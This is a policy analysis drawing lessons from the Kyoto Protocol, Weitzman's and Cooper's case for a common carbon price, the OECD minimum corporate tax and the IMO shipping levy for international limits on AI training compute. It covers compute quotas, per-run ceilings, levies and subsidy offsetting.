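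Almer and Winkler instead built an artificial comparison for each of 15 Western countries. A "synthetic" Germany, for instance, would be an average of countries without targets, weighted so that its emissions and economy match the real Germany's as closely as possible before the Protocol. If the real Germany then emits less than the synthetic one, the difference is the estimated effect. They also ran the analysis with US states in place of other countries, because the states are closer to Western Europe in wealth and emission trends. They found no significant lasting effect for any of the 15 countries, whether they dated the Protocol from its adoption, from each country's ratification or from its entry into force. The same method did detect the effect of the Soviet collapse on Poland's emissions.

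Researchers still disagree about the Protocol's effect. Maamoun (2019), in *The Kyoto protocol*, used a related method and reached a more favourable result, a reduction of about 7% according to Climate Foresight's *Yes, it was a success*. In Climate Foresight's *Success or failure?*, Winkler replies that countries met the overall target "more by coincidence". The Protocol most likely reduced emissions by between 0% and 7%. Even 7% is much less than the fall caused by the Soviet collapse, which equalled 18.5% of the whole group's base-year emissions.

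In the Protocol's defence, the group would have met its overall target even without the surplus, according to Shishlov and colleagues. Morel and Shishlov calculate that, without the surplus and before counting forestry rules and project credits, the group would have missed the target by only 32 million tonnes a year. The targets would have required large further cuts only if the United States and Canada had also taken part, in which case the larger group would have been about 1.2 billion tonnes a year short without the surplus.

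The other defence is that the Protocol built systems that later climate policy could use. Countries reported their emissions every year under common rules, experts reviewed the reports, and registries recorded every transfer of allowances. These rules had some force. In late 2011, Ukraine temporarily lost the right to transfer credits because its emission reports were incomplete.

The European Union also linked its own carbon market to Kyoto's allowances. Bayer and Aklin (2020), in *The European Union emissions trading system reduced CO2*, estimate that this market prevented 1.2 billion tonnes of CO2 emissions between 2008 and 2016, almost half of the reductions EU governments had promised under Kyoto. The Protocol's share of the credit is unclear, because the EU approved the market in 2003, before anyone knew whether the Protocol would enter into force. There is a stronger case for crediting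 the Protocol with the reporting system, which it required.

### What this means for compute quotas

The base-year problem would be much worse for compute than it was for emissions. World emissions grew by about 1.6% a year between 1990 and 2010, so figures five years old would have been about 8% too low. Canada left the Protocol with emissions 26% above its target. Suppose that a state's total compute grows 2.5 times a year, which is slower than the fivefold growth in the compute behind leading language models. After five years, the state would have

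2.5⁵ ≈ 98

times as much compute as in the base year. A quota equal to its base-year compute would let it use about 1% of what it has. Even with figures only two years old, it would have to give up 84%. The Kyoto Protocol took seven years to enter into force, and over seven years compute at this rate would grow about 610 times.

Negotiators could multiply every quota by 98 to correct for growth. But this works only if compute grows at the same rate everywhere. Suppose that three states each start with one unit of compute and receive a quota of 98 units five years later:

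| Yearly growth | Compute after five years | Effect of a quota of 98 units |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 7.6 units | The quota is 13 times what the state uses |
| 2.5 times | 98 units | The quota matches what the state uses |
| 4 times | 1,024 units | The state must give up 90% of its compute |

Like Ukraine, the slow-growing state would have a large surplus that it did nothing to earn. Quotas could also be too generous because a state exaggerated its plans during the negotiations or later lost access to advanced chips.

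If states could trade compute quotas, sales of surplus quota could raise total compute use. For example, a state that may use 10²⁸ FLOP a year but needs only 2 × 10²⁷ could sell the rest to a state with leading AI developers, enough for 16 more training runs the size of Grok 4's. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it is emitted, but compute is probably more dangerous in the hands of developers who can train the most powerful models. Trading compute quotas would therefore be riskier than trading emission allowances, unless the agreement also capped the compute used in each training run.

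Letting countries save unused quotas for later would also be risky. Kyoto let countries carry all their surplus allowances into the second period. With AI, better algorithms make the same compute more useful over time. At the rate of progress that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute cites, a FLOP saved for two years could achieve as much as nine used today. Quotas on the use of compute should therefore expire at the end of each period.

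A state that expects to grow has good reason to reject any limit based on its past. Suppose it has 10% of the world's compute today and expects to have 30% in five years. If quotas follow today's shares, it will get only a third of the share it expected, while a state in relative decline will get a larger share than it would have had without an agreement. The economist Richard Cooper objected to national emission targets partly because rich and poor countries could not agree on how to divide them.

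Kyoto avoided this dispute by exempting developing countries, but a similar exemption for compute would not work for long. An exempt state with a hundredth of the leading state's compute would catch up in about five years if its compute grew 2.5-fold a year while the leader's was frozen. Frequent updates would keep quotas closer to actual use, but they would reward states for buying chips before each update. States could not raise their Kyoto baselines this way, because 1990 was already over when the negotiations began.

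Compute quotas would also need faster enforcement than Kyoto's targets had. The final data on Kyoto's first period became available only at the end of 2015, three years after the period ended. A country that emits too much can partly make up for it by emitting less later, but if a country exceeds its compute quota to train a dangerous model, using less compute in the next period won't undo the training.

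## Why did Cooper and Weitzman prefer a common price?

Cooper and Weitzman preferred a common carbon price mainly because they thought governments were more likely to agree on one. Cooper argued that no way of dividing up emission targets would satisfy both rich and poor countries. Weitzman added that a country bargaining over its own target wants a lenient one, but it also has a reason to favor a high price if every country must adopt it. His reasoning supports any rule that binds all states equally, which for AI includes a per-run ceiling as well as a levy.

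### Cooper's case against targets

Cooper (1998), in *Toward a Real Global Warming Treaty*, distinguished treaties that give each country a goal from treaties in which all countries agree to take the same action. The Kyoto Protocol set goals, but only for industrialized countries. Cooper calculated that goals strict enough to stop climate change would make the right to emit worth trillions of dollars, and he expected every rule for sharing out that right to fail:

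- If targets followed past emissions, fast-industrializing countries would refuse them. These countries needed more energy every year, and they blamed rich countries for most of the greenhouse gas already in the air.
- If targets followed population, rich countries would have to buy rights from poor ones. At $100 per ton of carbon (about $27 per ton of carbon dioxide), which Cooper considered a rather low price, an American family of four would pay about $2,200 a year to keep emitting as before. The United States as a whole might send $130 billion a year abroad, over ten times its foreign aid.
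- If every country cut its expected emissions by the same percentage, countries would argue about the forecasts instead. Developing countries would predict very fast growth, because a higher forecast would mean a higher limit.

Cooper also pointed out that a target does not reduce emissions until a government changes what its citizens do, and in practice governments can only do that by making emissions more expensive. He therefore wanted governments to negotiate the price directly. Every country would tax carbon at the same rate and keep the revenue. Firms that could cut emissions for less than the tax would do so, and the rest would pay. Nobody would have to decide in advance how much each country should cut.

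In *A Global Carbon Tax?*, Cooper (2004) found it hard to imagine effective targets that both China and the United States would accept. He also doubted that any US senator could vote for a permit market that might send billions of dollars to the governments of China, Cuba or Russia.

In *The Case for Charges on Greenhouse Gas Emissions*, Cooper suggested a modest starting charge of $15 per ton of carbon dioxide, which would add 13 cents to the price of a gallon of gasoline. He estimated that the charge would raise about $515 billion worldwide in 2015, or 0.7% of gross world product. The agreement could begin with the three or four dozen countries that produce most emissions, and they would review the rate every five or ten years.

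Cooper conceded several problems. Parliaments guard their power to tax, and even small energy taxes are unpopular. Countries already tax fuel at different rates, so he would add the same charge on top of existing taxes. Someone would then have to check that governments did not cancel it with subsidies. Nobody could know in advance how far a given tax would reduce emissions. He replied that Kyoto's targets were only a first step too, and that countries could adjust the tax as they learned.

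Nordhaus also favoured harmonized taxes, for further practical reasons. A tax needs no base year, so it does not reward countries that happened to pollute heavily in 1990. Its rate is known in advance, whereas the price of American sulfur permits rose from $70 a ton in 1996 to $1,500 in late 2005. Permits also encourage corruption, because a government can sell these valuable assets abroad. Nigeria emitted about 90 million tons of carbon dioxide a year, so at $20 a ton its allowances would have been worth $1.8 billion, three times its non-oil exports in 2000.

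### Weitzman's three criteria

Weitzman asked how the thing that countries negotiate about affects what they want from the negotiation. He proposed that it should have three properties.

One reason is that a common price is cost-effective, meaning that countries achieve their total reduction as cheaply as possible, because everyone cuts emissions up to the same cost per ton. National quotas can also be cost-effective if countries trade them.

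Weitzman also wanted a single number that negotiators would naturally converge on. The economist Thomas Schelling used the term "focal point" for an outcome that people settle on because it stands out, such as an equal split. In *On a World Climate Assembly and the Social Cost of Carbon*, Weitzman (2016) credits David Weisbach with comparing the obvious equal rules for permits and for a tax. Allocating the same number of permits per person would require enormous payments between countries, while setting the same tax rate everywhere and letting each country keep its revenue seems much easier to accept.

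Weitzman thought that arguably the most important property of a common price is that it creates a "countervailing force" against self-interest. A country that negotiates its own quota gains little from asking for a strict one, because it receives only a small share of the benefit of its own restraint. If it negotiates a common price, a higher price costs it more but also makes every other country cut emissions further. A common price is therefore a common commitment, in which each party accepts a stricter rule for itself because the same rule binds the others.

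### A model with ten states

A small example shows how strong this force can be. Suppose ten identical states each gain 1 from every unit of restraint by any state. A state that restrains itself by q units loses ½q², so each further unit adds a larger loss than the one before.

If a state chooses alone, its own restraint brings it a net gain of

q − ½q²

A state's net gain from its own restraint is largest at q = 1, because any further unit would cost the state more than the benefit of 1 it brings. If all ten states choose q = 1, each gains 10 from their combined restraint at a cost of ½, so each is 9.5 better off than with no restraint.

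Now suppose the states vote on a price p that will apply to all of them. Firms restrain themselves until one more unit would cost them more than the price, so every state ends up with q = p. The state's net gain is then

10p − ½p²

because a price that is higher by 1 produces ten more units of restraint, one in each state. The best price is 10, and every state votes for it. Each gains 100, pays 50 and is 50 better off. This is also the best outcome for the world, since one more unit of restraint is worth 1 to each of ten states and should go ahead as long as it costs less than 10. The tax payments do not appear in the sum because each state keeps its own revenue.

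If the states instead negotiated ten separate quotas, each state would want its own restraint to be 1, no matter what the others accepted. They might still agree on 10 each, but every state would be trying to get a better deal for itself.

### What unequal states want

Real states are not identical. With some simplifying assumptions, Weitzman derives the common price that state i would like best:

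Pᵢ = P* × (dᵢ / d̄) × (s̄ / sᵢ)

P* is the efficient price for the world. The harm that state i suffers from one more unit of emissions is dᵢ, and sᵢ is how much it cuts emissions when the price rises by one dollar. Both are per person, and d̄ and s̄ are the world averages. A state wants a price twice as high if it suffers twice the average harm, and half as high if its firms cut twice as much as average, because it then bears more of the cost.

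To settle these differences, Weitzman imagined a World Climate Assembly in which countries vote on the price, with votes weighted by population. Majority voting leads to the median preferred price, which half the world's people would want raised and half would want lowered. If all countries respond equally to the price, the winning price is efficient when the median harm per person equals the mean.

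Suppose that in the ten-state example, nine states gain only 0.5 from each unit of restraint and the tenth gains 5.5. The mean is still 1, so the efficient price is still 10. But the median is 0.5, and if the states have equal populations, the majority chooses a price of 5. The world's net gain is then 375, compared with 500 at the efficient price and about 84 if each state acts alone. A common price can therefore achieve most of the possible gain even if voters set it at half the efficient level.

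Weitzman cites a calculation by Matthew Kotchen in which the majority would choose a carbon price of $51 a ton when the efficient price is $40. He considers the two figures practically indistinguishable because estimates of the efficient price range from under $10 to over $100. That much uncertainty also makes the calculation only weak evidence that voters would choose a price close to the efficient one.

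### An experiment with common commitments

In *Focusing Climate Negotiations on a Uniform Common Commitment Can Promote Cooperation*, Schmidt and Ockenfels (2021) tested the idea on 500 people in a Munich laboratory. Participants in groups of four decided how much of their money to invest in a common project. In the main version, they had different amounts of money, and each unit invested cost the investor 1 and paid the four players 0.4, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, up to a limit. The group received 2.2 in total per unit, but no player could profit by investing alone.

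Before investing, the players could join a negotiation, which took one of three forms:

- With individual commitments, each player decided only how much to invest personally.
- With a tailored agreement, the players negotiated a separate amount for each of them, and all had to accept the same list. Schmidt and Ockenfels compare this to the negotiations over Kyoto's targets.
- With a uniform commitment, each player proposed one minimum investment for everybody, and the lowest proposal applied to all who took part.

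The uniform rule changes incentives in the same way as Weitzman's common price. If all four players invest one more unit, a player who receives 0.4 per unit invested puts in 1 and gets back 1.6. With three participants the player gets back 1.2, but with only two the return is 0.8, so the player loses by investing.

The table shows the average investment as a percentage of the amount that would have been best for the group.

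| Version of the game | Individual commitments | Tailored agreement | Uniform commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal players, promises enforced | 45% | 48% | 83% |
| Unequal players, promises not enforced | 34% | 34% | 52% |
| Equal players, promises enforced | 41% | 58% | 57% |

Unequal players invested far more under a uniform commitment. Even when it was not enforced, they invested slightly more than players under the other two kinds of commitment with enforcement. Free-riding did not undo this advantage, because 82% of players joined the negotiations over a uniform commitment when promises were enforced, about as many as with individual commitments.

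Tailored agreements did badly mainly because the players often failed to reach one. Only 43% of these negotiations succeeded, but those that did produced commitments worth 87% of the best level, compared with 89% among players who negotiated a uniform commitment. This comparison is somewhat unfair to tailored agreements, because they needed unanimity, while the lowest proposal for a uniform commitment took effect automatically. Real governments can reject a uniform rule too. However, unanimity cannot be the whole explanation, since equal players also needed it for tailored agreements and did just as well with them as with uniform ones. The difficulty seems to come from combining unanimity with unequal players, who have no obvious way to divide the burden.

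*A bargaining experiment on heterogeneity and side deals in climate negotiations* found a similar problem when players with high and low emissions bargained over reductions. The more one type offered to cut, the more the other type tried to keep its emissions close to what they would have been anyway. This fits Weitzman's expectation that concessions will not reliably produce concessions in return when each country negotiates its own target.

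Schmidt and Ockenfels recommend a minimum carbon price, but they did not compare prices with quantities. The investments in their game could represent either a carbon price or a reduction in emissions, so their results support a uniform quantity as much as a uniform price. A game among four students for about €20 also differs greatly from a treaty negotiation, and Schmidt and Ockenfels warn that the number of parties might change the result.

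### Objections and replies

Critics can object that some countries would lose from a common price and demand compensation, and that negotiating a payment to each of them could be as hard as negotiating quotas. Weitzman replies that these payments would be smaller than the sums at stake under quotas. Suppose a country emits 100 tons, and a charge of $1 a ton leads its firms to cut one ton. The country keeps the $99 it collects from its firms, so it loses only the cost of the cut, around 50 cents. If it instead received a quota of 79 tons and permits cost $1 each, its firms would make the same cut and buy 20 permits from abroad, costing the country another $20. Weitzman is unsure how far this argument extends to large charges.

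Nordhaus thinks poor countries will need financial help under either system. He also points out that taxes have a political disadvantage, because the help has to be paid openly, whereas negotiators can hide it in generous allowances if the treaty uses quotas. Weitzman, by contrast, thought permit trading would make transfers more visible. Both may be right, because generous allowances attract little attention when countries sign a treaty but a lot when one government has to pay another for them.

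Unequal states pose another problem besides compensation. Cooper notes that people in Canada and Russia may expect to benefit from some warming. In Weitzman's formula, a country that expects no harm wants a price of zero, and the countervailing force does not affect it.

A second weakness is that no World Climate Assembly exists. United Nations climate talks work by consensus, so a single reluctant country can hold everyone to the price it prefers. Weitzman calls it "truly a heroic assumption" that enough countries would accept majority rule, and he uses the assembly mainly to work out what negotiators would want. This is a reasonable way to compare prices with quotas, but it leaves out each country's decision whether to join.

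A common price makes members want a strict agreement, but it also makes staying out more attractive. In the ten-state example, if one of the identical states stays out, the other nine prefer a price of 9 and restrain themselves by 81 units in total. The outsider still restrains itself by 1 unit for its own benefit and ends up 81.5 better off, compared with 50 if it had joined. Weitzman suggests penalizing outsiders with tariffs like those Nordhaus proposes for a "climate club".

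The most important objection for AI is that countries can also make a common commitment to a quantity. Weitzman concedes that if countries had already agreed on each one's share of world emissions, they could negotiate over the total, and a country that asked for a lower total would restrict everyone else along with itself. He replies that they would first have to negotiate the shares, and each would want the largest share it could get. Equal percentage cuts would not solve this, because countries would argue about the baseline. Equal shares per person would require huge transfers.

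Countries could also make their quantities depend on each other without agreeing on shares. *Combating climate change with matching-commitment agreements* analyses a game in which two countries promise to match each other's reductions at rates they choose themselves. If both can break their promises, those promises become "cheap talk" and neither country reduces its emissions. Weitzman's common price also needs enforcement.

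### Which of these arguments apply to AI?

Cooper's argument applies directly to national compute quotas, which would be valuable rights that states have to divide among themselves. Weitzman's countervailing force also applies to AI if the harm crosses borders, but the force is weaker where one state hosts most of the activity.

This follows from his formula. A state choosing a price only for itself would set it equal to the harm it suffers from each unit of the activity. Its preferred common price is that harm divided by its share of the worldwide restraint that a higher price would cause. In the ten-state example, each state's share is one tenth, so its preferred price rises from 1 to 10.

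Suppose each state's share of restraint matched its share of AI compute, which Bogaart and colleagues report as 72% for the United States and about 10% for China. The United States would then prefer a common levy only 1 / 0.72 ≈ 1.4 times the levy it would choose alone. The multiple would be about 10 for China and 100 for a state with 1% of the compute. A high levy would get the United States little extra restraint from others, while states with hardly any compute could vote for a very high one and give up almost nothing themselves. If most voters lived in such states and expected as much harm as everyone else, majority voting would produce a levy well above the efficient rate. The United States would be unlikely to accept that, so it would probably want a lower rate or something else in return. These figures leave out future growth in other countries, which would give the United States more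 reason to want a common rule, and any advantage it sees in slowing down a rival.

The same reasoning applies to a per-run ceiling. Suppose each of the ten identical states has one developer that would train a model with 20 units of compute without a ceiling, and restraint has the same costs and benefits as before. A state that sets a ceiling only for its own developer will choose 19 units. If the ceiling applies to all ten developers, every state prefers a ceiling of 10 units, the amount each developer would use under a common levy of 10. A stricter common ceiling also restrains the other states' developers, so it creates the same countervailing force as a higher common levy.

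States also don't have to negotiate shares before they can agree on a ceiling. Weitzman's reply to quantity rules works for carbon because countries differ so much in size that no equal national limit would make sense. A per-run ceiling limits each training run instead of each country, so it needs neither a baseline nor a population formula. His argument therefore counts against national quotas, but not against every cap. A per-run ceiling may even be a better focal point than a levy, because most of the proposed ceilings are powers of ten, such as 10²⁴ or 10²⁵ FLOP, whereas nobody knows what levy rate would match the harm from AI training. But the proposed bans still differ by a factor of 1,000, so the number would be hard to choose even if states agreed to negotiate over only one.

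Of his three criteria, only cost-effectiveness favours a levy over a per-run ceiling. Suppose forgoing q units of compute costs one developer ¼q² and another of the same size ½q². A levy of 10 per unit leads them to forgo 20 and 10 units respectively, at a total cost of 150. A ceiling that makes each forgo 15 units saves the same amount of compute but costs about 169, because both must make the same cut despite their different costs.

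This advantage matters if the aim is to reduce the total amount of compute. For carbon, the total is what matters, and Nordhaus adds that warming depends on the stock of greenhouse gases accumulated over many years, so a temporary overshoot does little extra damage. But if the main danger from AI is that a single very large training run produces a dangerous system, cuts by other developers cannot make up for that run. A levy that left one developer willing to pay for the run would fail, even if it reduced total compute at the lowest possible cost.

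## What happened when states negotiated a common levy?

Weitzman could not prove that governments would agree on a common price more easily than on quotas, but two negotiations provide some evidence. More than 140 countries agreed on a minimum tax rate for large companies, although the United States later obtained an exemption from parts of it. Governments also drafted a worldwide charge on ship emissions, but the United States and several oil producers have blocked it since 2025. In both cases governments could agree on a charge but struggled to keep the most powerful state in the agreement.

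### The global minimum corporate tax

Corporate tax rates have fallen for over forty years, partly because countries compete for companies by taxing them less. Goldstein (2026), in *Despite US exemptions, the show goes on*, describes the attempt to stop this with a common minimum rate. The attempt began in 2016 and led to a 2021 agreement, known as Pillar Two, that large multinational companies should pay at least 15% tax on their profits in every country where they operate. Governments negotiated it through the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, and over 65 countries have begun to implement it.

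A government can still tax profits below the minimum rate, but other governments may then collect the difference. RSM's *OECD package offers path for US multinational enterprises* lists the order in which they may do so. In a hypothetical example, a German company earns $100 million in a country that taxes profits at 5%. It pays $5 million there, $10 million less than the 15% minimum would require.

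- The low-tax country can collect the $10 million itself, through a domestic top-up tax.
- If it does not, Germany can collect the money as the company's home country.
- If Germany does not either, other countries where the company operates can collect it.

The company pays $15 million in every case, so the low-tax country no longer attracts it by charging less. Charging less only gives $10 million to another government. This reverses the usual incentive to free-ride, because a country that stays out of Pillar Two loses revenue and gains little. The rules can also work before every country joins, if enough large economies apply them. Goldstein reports that most low-tax countries have now adopted the minimum tax.

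The rate was also easy for most governments to accept. Windfall Trust's *A Progressive Global Corporate Tax For the Age of AI* puts the average corporate tax rate in OECD countries at about 20% and cites an OECD estimate that the floor would raise $155–190 billion a year. Most rich countries could therefore gain revenue without raising their own rates. A levy on AI training would be harder to agree on, because it would slow an industry that many governments want to attract.

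### How the United States obtained an exemption

The top-up rules allowed foreign governments to tax American companies that paid too little tax elsewhere. The Biden administration had helped negotiate this system, but the Trump administration saw it as a violation of US sovereignty and objected that the United States already had its own minimum tax on foreign profits. When he took office in 2025, Trump declared that the deal had "no force or effect" in the United States, according to Albany Advertiser's *Global minimum tax deal update backed by 145 countries* (2026).

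Congress then considered a retaliatory tax, Section 899. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that opposes Pillar Two, writes that this threat led the G7 to agree to an exemption in June 2025, after which Congress dropped the tax. The wider group of 147 countries and jurisdictions adopted the resulting "side-by-side" package on 5 January 2026.

Since the start of 2026, neither foreign home countries nor third countries can collect top-up taxes from groups with an American parent company. The country where such a group earns its profit can still collect a domestic top-up (EY, 2026). The United States applies its own 14% minimum rate to its companies' foreign profits, but it uses their worldwide average instead of assessing each country separately.

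Suppose an American company earns $100 million in a country with no corporate tax and another $100 million in a country that taxes it at 28%. Its average rate is 14%, so it owes nothing more at home, leaving aside the details of US tax credits. Under the original agreement, it would have owed a top-up of $15 million on its untaxed profit. Now only the country with no corporate tax can collect that money, so it can again use low taxes to attract American companies. Wolters Kluwer's *The Side-by-Side Package and the fate of the Global Minimum Tax* warns that countries may see less reason to adopt a domestic top-up tax.

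Other countries can apply for the same exemption if they have a corporate tax rate of at least 20%, a minimum tax of about 15% on domestic profits and a broad tax on foreign profits. So far only the United States has qualified, though Wolters Kluwer expects that China, India and Brazil may apply. Cato argues that the United States also made concessions, since it raised its minimum rate on foreign profits from about 13% to 14% and stopped exempting part of the income from physical assets.

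Observers disagree about how much the exemption weakens the agreement. Cato notes that American companies earn over 40% of the profits that Pillar Two could tax, and expects the system to shrink into a costly European project. More than ten EU governments have already raised concerns about its rules. Goldstein replies that countries still want the revenue from domestic top-up taxes, and that improving an existing agreement is easier than starting again. Much of the system does survive, as he says, but it now relies more on low-tax countries choosing to tax American companies, and the exemption removed the main penalty for not doing so. The members plan to review the effects by 2029.

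Low-tax countries could not obtain a similar exemption on their own because they had little to threaten others with. The United States could threaten to tax foreign companies and investors in the world's largest economy. Most governments probably valued avoiding those taxes more than the top-up taxes they could have collected from American companies.

### The charge on ships

Ships cause nearly 3% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions, and no single country is responsible for most of what they emit at sea. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, therefore proposed common rules for them. Its Net-Zero Framework would cover ships of more than 5,000 gross tons, which produce over 85% of the sector's emissions, according to PortNews' *IMO postpones vote on global shipping emissions rules until at least 2027* (2026).

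The framework combines a quantity rule with a price. Each year from 2028 to 2035, ships would have to meet two targets for the emissions per unit of energy in their fuel, one stricter than the other. Ships that missed a target would have to buy "remedial units", which would cost more for emissions above the more lenient target. Suppose the targets are 80 and 90 grams per unit of energy. A ship that emits 75 grams pays nothing. A ship that emits 100 grams pays a lower price for its emissions between 80 and 90 grams and a higher price for those above 90. The money would go into a fund to reward cleaner ships and help developing countries.

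Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) reports that small island states originally asked for a flat levy on all shipping emissions. That would have been much closer to Weitzman's common price. Negotiators instead had to agree on two series of targets, the prices for missing them, and how to use the fund. The framework is therefore an imperfect test of Weitzman's idea that governments can agree more easily on a single number.

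IMO members approved the framework in April 2025 and met in October to vote on adopting it. Trump called it a "Global Green New Scam Tax on Shipping" and threatened sanctions against countries that voted for it, according to The Straits Times' *Moment of truth for maritime industry at London meet*. Saudi Arabia and Russia also opposed it. The members narrowly decided to postpone the adoption vote for a year.

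Countries were still almost evenly divided when they met again in spring 2026. DatamarNews' *IMO Net Zero Framework survives assault but adoption remains uncertain* counted 55 that spoke for the framework and 51 that wanted to reopen or weaken it. After two more rounds of talks, the December meeting ended without a carbon price. Members approved a weaker text as the basis for further negotiations. The text starts with a single series of targets but leaves their level open, and it would let companies invest in cleaner shipping instead of paying into the fund. The rules could not take effect before 2029.

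A simpler design might not have changed the American position. The United States rejects any global carbon levy and has proposed a voluntary reward scheme instead, according to The Straits Times' *UN shipping agency talks end without carbon price deal*. The fund was a separate problem because many shipping companies doubt that the IMO can manage such large sums. A levy like Cooper's, whose revenue stays with national governments, would avoid that problem.

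Many companies nevertheless want a global rule. *IMO Net-Zero Framework Faces Major Overhaul as Climate Talks Stall Again* (Schuler, 2026) reports that, before the December meeting, 107 shipping organizations asked governments to agree on a workable one. Without a global rule, countries may introduce their own charges, and a ship could pay several times for the same emissions. AI developers might support a common levy for the same reason if many countries started to tax them separately.

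Pillar Two probably survived American opposition better than the shipping framework because many countries had already written it into their own laws. The shipping framework needed a vote at the IMO before any of it could take effect, so the United States could stop it by pressuring enough governments beforehand. Supporters of an AI levy could reduce this risk by choosing a form that a small group of countries can introduce without waiting for the rest.

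### Carbon prices without a treaty

Countries have also introduced carbon prices on their own. The World Bank's *Direct carbon pricing covers nearly one third of global emissions* (2026) counts 87 carbon taxes and permit markets, covering just over 29% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions. The average price is nearly $21 a ton. If that figure excludes unpriced emissions, the average across all emissions is only about $6. Carbon prices raised $107 billion in 2025, about a fifth of what Cooper expected from a worldwide charge of $15 a ton.

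Carbon prices vary widely around the average. In *How much are people across the world paying for their carbon emissions?*, Ritchie and Rosado (2026) find that less than 0.5% of carbon dioxide emissions face a price above $100 a ton, which is roughly the median estimate of the damage a ton causes. Most carbon pricing schemes charge less than $10 a ton. The share of emissions with a carbon price has grown from 7% in 2010 to about 30%, so governments do adopt carbon prices without a treaty, but those prices have not converged.

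To bring these prices closer together, staff at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) recommended in 2021 that a few large economies negotiate a minimum price among themselves (Parry, Black and Roaf, *Proposal for an International Carbon Price Floor among Large Emitters*). Each country could charge more than the minimum and could use either taxes or permit markets. To make the agreement fairer, the minimum in 2030 could be $75 a ton for rich countries, $50 for countries such as China and $25 for countries such as India. The table compares these floors with current prices from the World Bank's *Carbon Pricing Dashboard*.

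| Economy | Price per ton in 2026 | Share of its emissions covered | Suggested floor for 2030 (in 2018 dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union (permit market) | $85 | 36% | $75 |
| South Korea (permit market) | $10 | 78% | $75 |
| Japan (carbon tax) | $2 | 80% | $75 |
| China (permit market) | $12 | 52% | $50 |
| India (permit market, began in 2026) | No price yet | 11% | $25 |

Parry and colleagues estimated what would happen if China, India, the United States, the EU, the United Kingdom and Canada adopted such a floor. Those governments' existing pledges alone would put emissions in 2030 about 11% below the level expected without new policies. Adding a uniform floor of $50 would increase the reduction to 23.4%, and the three separate floors would achieve almost as much, at 22.6%.

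Setting a few prices instead of one might also make agreement easier. Weitzman wanted countries to negotiate a single price, but Parry and colleagues warn that this could be harder because a uniform price leaves less room to accommodate poorer countries. Like Weitzman, they still prefer negotiating prices to negotiating a separate emission target for each country.

Canada has been described as a good model for a price floor. The federal government set a minimum carbon price, which provinces could meet with their own taxes or permit markets. If a province fell short, the federal government imposed its own charge. But Canada ended its federal charge on fuel in April 2025, which was the main reason carbon tax revenue worldwide fell by 20% that year, according to H2 Bulletin's *Global carbon pricing revenues top US$107bn as ETS markets strengthen*. Canada still prices industrial emissions, at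 about $68 a ton. An international floor would need to survive policy changes in many countries, and Canada's experience shows that a floor can partly collapse even within one.

### AI in international tax talks

The United States has already objected to including AI in international talks about digital taxes. In June 2026, Rebecca Burch, the Treasury official who leads the US delegation to the OECD, said that governments would never finish defining the problem if they included AI, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Has No Place in Global Digital Tax Talks, US Official Says* (2026). She was speaking about taxing the digital economy, so we can't infer from her remark how the United States would respond to a levy meant to reduce catastrophic risk.

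Her concern about definitions is reasonable. In Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026), the economist Douglas Holtz-Eakin asks what would count as one robot under a robot tax. A levy on large training runs would be easier to define, because it needs only a measure of compute and a threshold. But even a simple rate can require complicated rules. Pillar Two's members agreed on 15%, then also had to decide which profits and tax incentives to count and who could collect the difference.

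Windfall Trust, a non-profit concerned with the economic effects of AI, proposes building on Pillar Two with a higher minimum tax, perhaps 25%, on the most profitable multinationals. It roughly estimates that this would raise at least $400 billion a year. The plan would also let countries tax more of these companies' profits based on where their customers live. Windfall Trust admits that tax experts will doubt the plan is feasible, and presents it as a long-term strategy in case AI concentrates profits in a few companies.

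A higher profit tax could spread the gains from AI more widely, but it would do little to prevent dangerous training runs. A developer that makes no profit would owe nothing, even if it trained the most powerful model. Companies can also generally deduct their costs, so spending more on training would reduce their taxable profit.

An AI levy could instead borrow Pillar Two's top-up rule. At the illustrative floor rate used earlier, the developer of a training run the size of Grok 4's would owe $490 million. If the country with the data centre charged nothing, the developer's home country could collect the full amount. The data-centre country would then have a good reason to charge the levy itself, because the developer would pay the same either way.

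This would work best against small countries that host data centres for foreign developers, and much less well against the United States, which is home to many leading developers and most AI compute. Other countries could charge American developers for access to their markets. For example, a group of countries that accounts for 30% of a developer's sales could collect 30% of the unpaid levy, or $147 million. But the United States threatened to retaliate against a very similar rule in Pillar Two, and a developer that used its model only internally would have no foreign sales to tax.

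A compute cap would not avoid this problem, since the United States also refused Kyoto's quantity targets. With either a levy or a cap, other countries might have to exempt the United States in return for equivalent rules at home. For AI, those rules would have to apply to each large training run separately. If the United States only had to meet the minimum rate on average, as it does with its tax on foreign profits, it could tax smaller runs heavily and leave the largest one untaxed.

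## Can a state cancel an agreed levy with subsidies?

A state that has agreed to a common levy can collect it in full and still cancel most of its effect by giving the developers who pay it subsidies, tax breaks or cheap inputs for the taxed activity. This is called fiscal offsetting. The parties could count subsidies against the levy, but auditors would miss some of them, and a state that owns its AI laboratory can cancel the levy at no cost to itself. Paying the revenue into an international fund would largely prevent offsetting, but few governments would like to do so.

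### How a subsidy cancels a levy

Suppose an agreement sets a levy of $1.00 per chip-hour, meaning one hour's use of one AI chip. A government collects the dollar but gives back $0.70 per chip-hour through cheap power and tax credits. The net levy, meaning the agreed levy minus subsidies per unit of compute, is only $0.30. The full levy would have stopped any use of a chip worth less than $1.00 per hour above its ordinary cost, but the net levy stops only uses worth less than $0.30 per hour above it.

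A subsidy weakens the levy's incentive to use less compute if the subsidy grows with compute use. Suppose a developer uses 10 million chip-hours, pays a $10 million levy and gets $7 million back, for a net bill of $3 million. If the $7 million is a lump sum that doesn't vary with compute use, the developer still saves $1 for each chip-hour it gives up. If the government instead pays $0.70 per chip-hour, the developer saves only $0.30.

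*Global Carbon Pricing* (Cramton, MacKay and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a petrol tax that collects $500 per person on average and pays everyone $500 back. A driver who buys less petrol pays less tax but gets the same refund, so the refund does not weaken the incentive to buy less. A government could return an AI levy to its citizens in the same way. Lump sums for developers are riskier, because a company short of money could spend them on a training run it could not otherwise afford.

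### Why a state would do this

Economists noticed this problem while studying proposals for a common carbon tax. Copeland (2023), in *Trade, Policy Substitution, and International Carbon Tax Agreements*, credits Michael Hoel with raising it first, in 1991. Jonathan Wiener called it "fiscal cushioning" in 1999, and David Victor discussed it in his 2001 book on the collapse of the Kyoto Protocol.

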